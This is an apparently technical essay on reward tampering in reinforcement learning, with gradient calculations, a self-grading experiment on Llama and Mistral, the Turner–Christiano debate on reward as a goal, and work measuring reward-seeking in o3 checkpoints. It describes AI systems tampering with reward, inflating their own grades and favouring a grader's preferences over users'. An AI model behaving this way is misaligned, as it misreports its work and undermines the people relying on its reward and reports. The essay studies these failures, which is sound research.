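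### Maximal reward only while the agent tampers

In the two-action example, let A be tampering, with a reward of 1, and let B be the intended task, which the agent does badly, with a reward of 0.1. If the agent tampers with probability 0.99, the average gradient is

$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B) = 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.009$$

The average reward is 0.991, so a plot of it would look flat at the top. The update is small but still favours tampering.

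Nearly all of this push comes from the rare rounds in which the agent does the task. With a baseline of 0.991, tampering has an advantage of 0.009 and doing the task has an advantage of −0.891. Tampering rounds contribute about 0.00009 to the average gradient, and task rounds contribute about 0.0088. If every update equals its average and the learning rate is 0.1, the probability of tampering takes about 10,000 rounds to rise from 0.99 to 0.999, and the agent does the task about 26 times in those rounds.

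Africa and Ting proved a version of this for tasks with many steps. They assume that tampering is available in every state and always earns 1, and that honest actions earn at most some lower amount $r_{\text{task}}$. After an honest action, the agent can do no better than return to tampering, so it loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ compared with tampering throughout, whatever the discount factor.

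The loss is larger if an action could prevent future tampering. Suppose an action earns 1 now but carries a 1 percent chance that operators restore the original reward, after which the agent earns 0.1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the futures with and without tampering are worth 100 and 10, so the expected loss is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 90 \approx 0.89$, about as much as the agent would lose by skipping tampering for one step. A policy-gradient learner can learn this difference only by sampling such actions and sometimes losing control of its reward.

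Repairing the reward program doesn't quickly stop the agent from tampering. If tampering earned a reward of 0 after the repair and the task still earned 0.1, the agent would take about 10,800 average updates to get from a tampering probability of 0.99 down to 0.5. The change would be slow because the agent would rarely do the task at first and would get little reward when it did.

The reward also doesn't shape what else the agent does while it tampers. Suppose it can tamper and tidy a room, or tamper and sit idle, and both earn 1. If one set of parameters determines whether it tampers and a separate set determines whether it tidies, the average gradient for the second set is zero, so wireheading doesn't train the agent to tidy or to sit idle.

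When the same parameters affect both choices, the update can favour the behaviour that was already more likely. Suppose the policy has three logits, which give tampering while tidying a probability of 0.80, tampering while idle 0.19 and the intended task 0.01. The average change in a logit is its action's probability times its advantage. Both kinds of tampering have an advantage of 0.009, so the tidying logit rises about four times as fast as the idling logit. By the time the task's probability has fallen to 0.001, the odds of tidying over idling have risen from about 4:1 to about 11:1, although both always earned the same reward.

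Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning* that the expected-return objective often causes policies to collapse onto a few of many comparably good outcomes, and that weak exploration does not fully explain this collapse. In the example, the effect occurs only because the agent still sometimes does the task. If all three actions earned 1, every advantage would be zero.

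### When language models graded themselves

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting is a small test of reward that depends on tampering. It had three conditions. In the control condition, an external check set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from control over the reward, not from self-grading itself.

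Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each learned three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, was the accuracy score for summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the two self-grading conditions, the model wrote an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1. The same advantage scaled the update for both the answer and the grade.

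In the selfgrade condition, Llama's reward on summaries levelled off near the maximum while its accuracy stayed very low. Average grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 in the honest condition. The models overrated their summaries even when they had nothing to gain, and control over the reward added about 0.37 more. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition and did not exceed it in the honest condition.

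Once a model gives nearly every answer a high grade, its reward hardly depends on the answer, so the average update does little to improve or worsen its answers. This fits Llama's flat accuracy and Mistral's steady 0.75 on arithmetic. Mistral kept that accuracy while it inflated its grades, much like the imaginary agent that tidies while it tampers. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward that add up. But only the grade counted in this setup, so I think the simpler explanation is that Mistral kept the ability it already had.

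The experiment doesn't show whether the policy stopped changing after its reward levelled off, because Africa and Ting did not measure the updates. The shrinking advantages aren't enough to tell, because the training program capped gradient length at 1, so smaller advantages would have meant smaller steps only once the gradients fell below that cap. The runs were also short, and both models are small by current standards.

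### Does training make reward the agent's goal?

An agent that pins its reward will keep following its existing policy, so its behavior depends on its earlier training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent's policy without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to notice the trash and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates, but training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

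Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward depend on the agent trying every action, which would soon destroy a real agent. He also points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans don't mainly aim at that. Later in 2022, he withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and he now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This fits the updates described so far, where the same reward can raise or lower an action's probability depending on the baseline.

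If Turner is right, a trash-collecting robot whose reward became constant would go on collecting trash. His colleague Quintin Pope adds that an AI might want to control the reward button to keep anyone from changing its values. Constant return would serve that purpose if it stopped policy updates, but that doesn't settle whether a planning agent would protect its reward this way.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the strongest reply, in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a model understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Limited exploration prevents this only if reward and task completion coincide almost perfectly in training, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave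 the example of an AI that learns from human ratings and can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

We can see this in the two-action example if A is reward-seeking, B is task-seeking, and A earns just 0.01 more. At a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 13,300 average updates. The calculation assumes that the agent samples both actions. Turner's argument still has some force here, because a model that never reasons about reward can't have that reasoning strengthened. Steve Byrnes also objected that reward isn't the only influence, since regularization (a preference for some parameter values over others) could favour a policy that earns slightly less.

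Turner has since given up part of his case. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he writes that he had not properly considered that language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the beginning. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that mainly pursues its reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He argues that most reported "reward hacking" consists of unintended solutions to the task, such as hardcoding the answers to software tests.

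More recent evidence favours Christiano on at least one point. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and a user or developer who preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the user's or developer's.

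This difference tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. The result shows that this training run made beliefs about reward more influential, but not whether reward had become the model's main goal.

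If its parameters froze, such a model would keep doing what it believed the grader rewarded, whereas Turner's robot would keep collecting trash. In both cases, the average policy gradient is zero because the return is constant.

### Limiting what one reward can reinforce

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposed a way to keep a high reward from reinforcing the same action without limit. The standard advantage compares the outcome with the value of the state, $v(s)$. Their version compares it with $q(s,a)$, the predicted return from the action that the agent took:

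$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma v(s') - q(s,a)$$

They illustrate the difference with an agent that earns 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for writing "party". Each update adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit and replaces the value estimate with the latest reward. Under the standard rule, the estimate falls to 0.5 whenever the agent writes "party", so the next "wedding" has a positive advantage again, and its logit can grow forever. Under the modified rule, the first "wedding" adds 1 to its logit and the first "party" adds 0.5. The predictions are then correct and the updates stop. An agent that started at even odds ends up writing "wedding" about 62 percent of the time.

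Under this rule, if the return is constant, all the predictions start equal and the agent keeps sampling every action, each logit eventually rises by the same amount, so the policy goes back to its starting odds. A running-average baseline instead leaves a lasting shift towards or away from whichever actions the agent happened to sample early on.

Turner and Einhorn imagine an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, and already wireheads 99 percent of the time. The standard advantage keeps raising the wireheading logit. Their modified advantage adds at most 100 to that logit and at most 10 to the pizza logit. They put the final probability of pizza at about 0.02 percent, but this doesn't follow from their rule. A gap of 90 gives odds of $e^{-90}$, about 1 in $10^{39}$, before counting the agent's initial preference for wireheading. The agent would also probably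 wirehead first, and then almost certainly never sample pizza after that.

So reinforcement is limited, but how much the limit helps depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 1 for tampering and 0.1 for the task, an agent that started at even odds would end up tampering 71 percent of the time. If the predictions moved only a tenth of the way to each new reward, every action would receive ten times as much total reinforcement, and the agent would end up tampering 99.99 percent of the time.

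Under the modified rule, the agent would also keep taking bad actions occasionally. One commenter asked about a robot that gets a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a coworker. If the robot started out equally likely to choose either action, it would still choose the dangerous one about once in 24,000 times, however much it trained.

These calculations use a separate table entry for every prediction and logit. To test a neural network, Einhorn trained a tiny three-layer transformer on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which it played each move against its own previous move. Alternating between cooperation and defection earned the most, and PPO settled on that strategy immediately. With the modified advantage, the network at first alternated most of the time, then its strategy slowly became more mixed over 10,000 epochs. The results were inconsistent across ten trials.

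Turner and Einhorn suspected that the agent was moving towards choosing all strategies equally often, which would mean losing what it had learned from the rewards. The outcome also depended on details such as whether they normalized the advantages. They had hoped to compare the two methods on language models playing text adventures, but the models never learned to play.

Oliver Sourbut disagreed with the post about why a policy collapses onto one action. He blamed poor exploration rather than the fluctuating value estimate, and attributed the fluctuations to the constant learning rate. Turner replied that the modified rule settles down even with a constant learning rate, so the fluctuations must have caused the collapse in the example.

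Sourbut seems right about the fluctuations. If the value estimate were always correct, the average gradient in the wedding example would still be $0.5\,p(1-p)$ in favour of "wedding", and the probability of "wedding" would still approach 1. The modified rule prevents this by changing where the policy settles, not by steadying the estimate. But exploration can't be the whole explanation either, since the average gradient already accounts for both words. Likewise, a perfect critic would leave the average gradient of 0.009 towards tampering unchanged.
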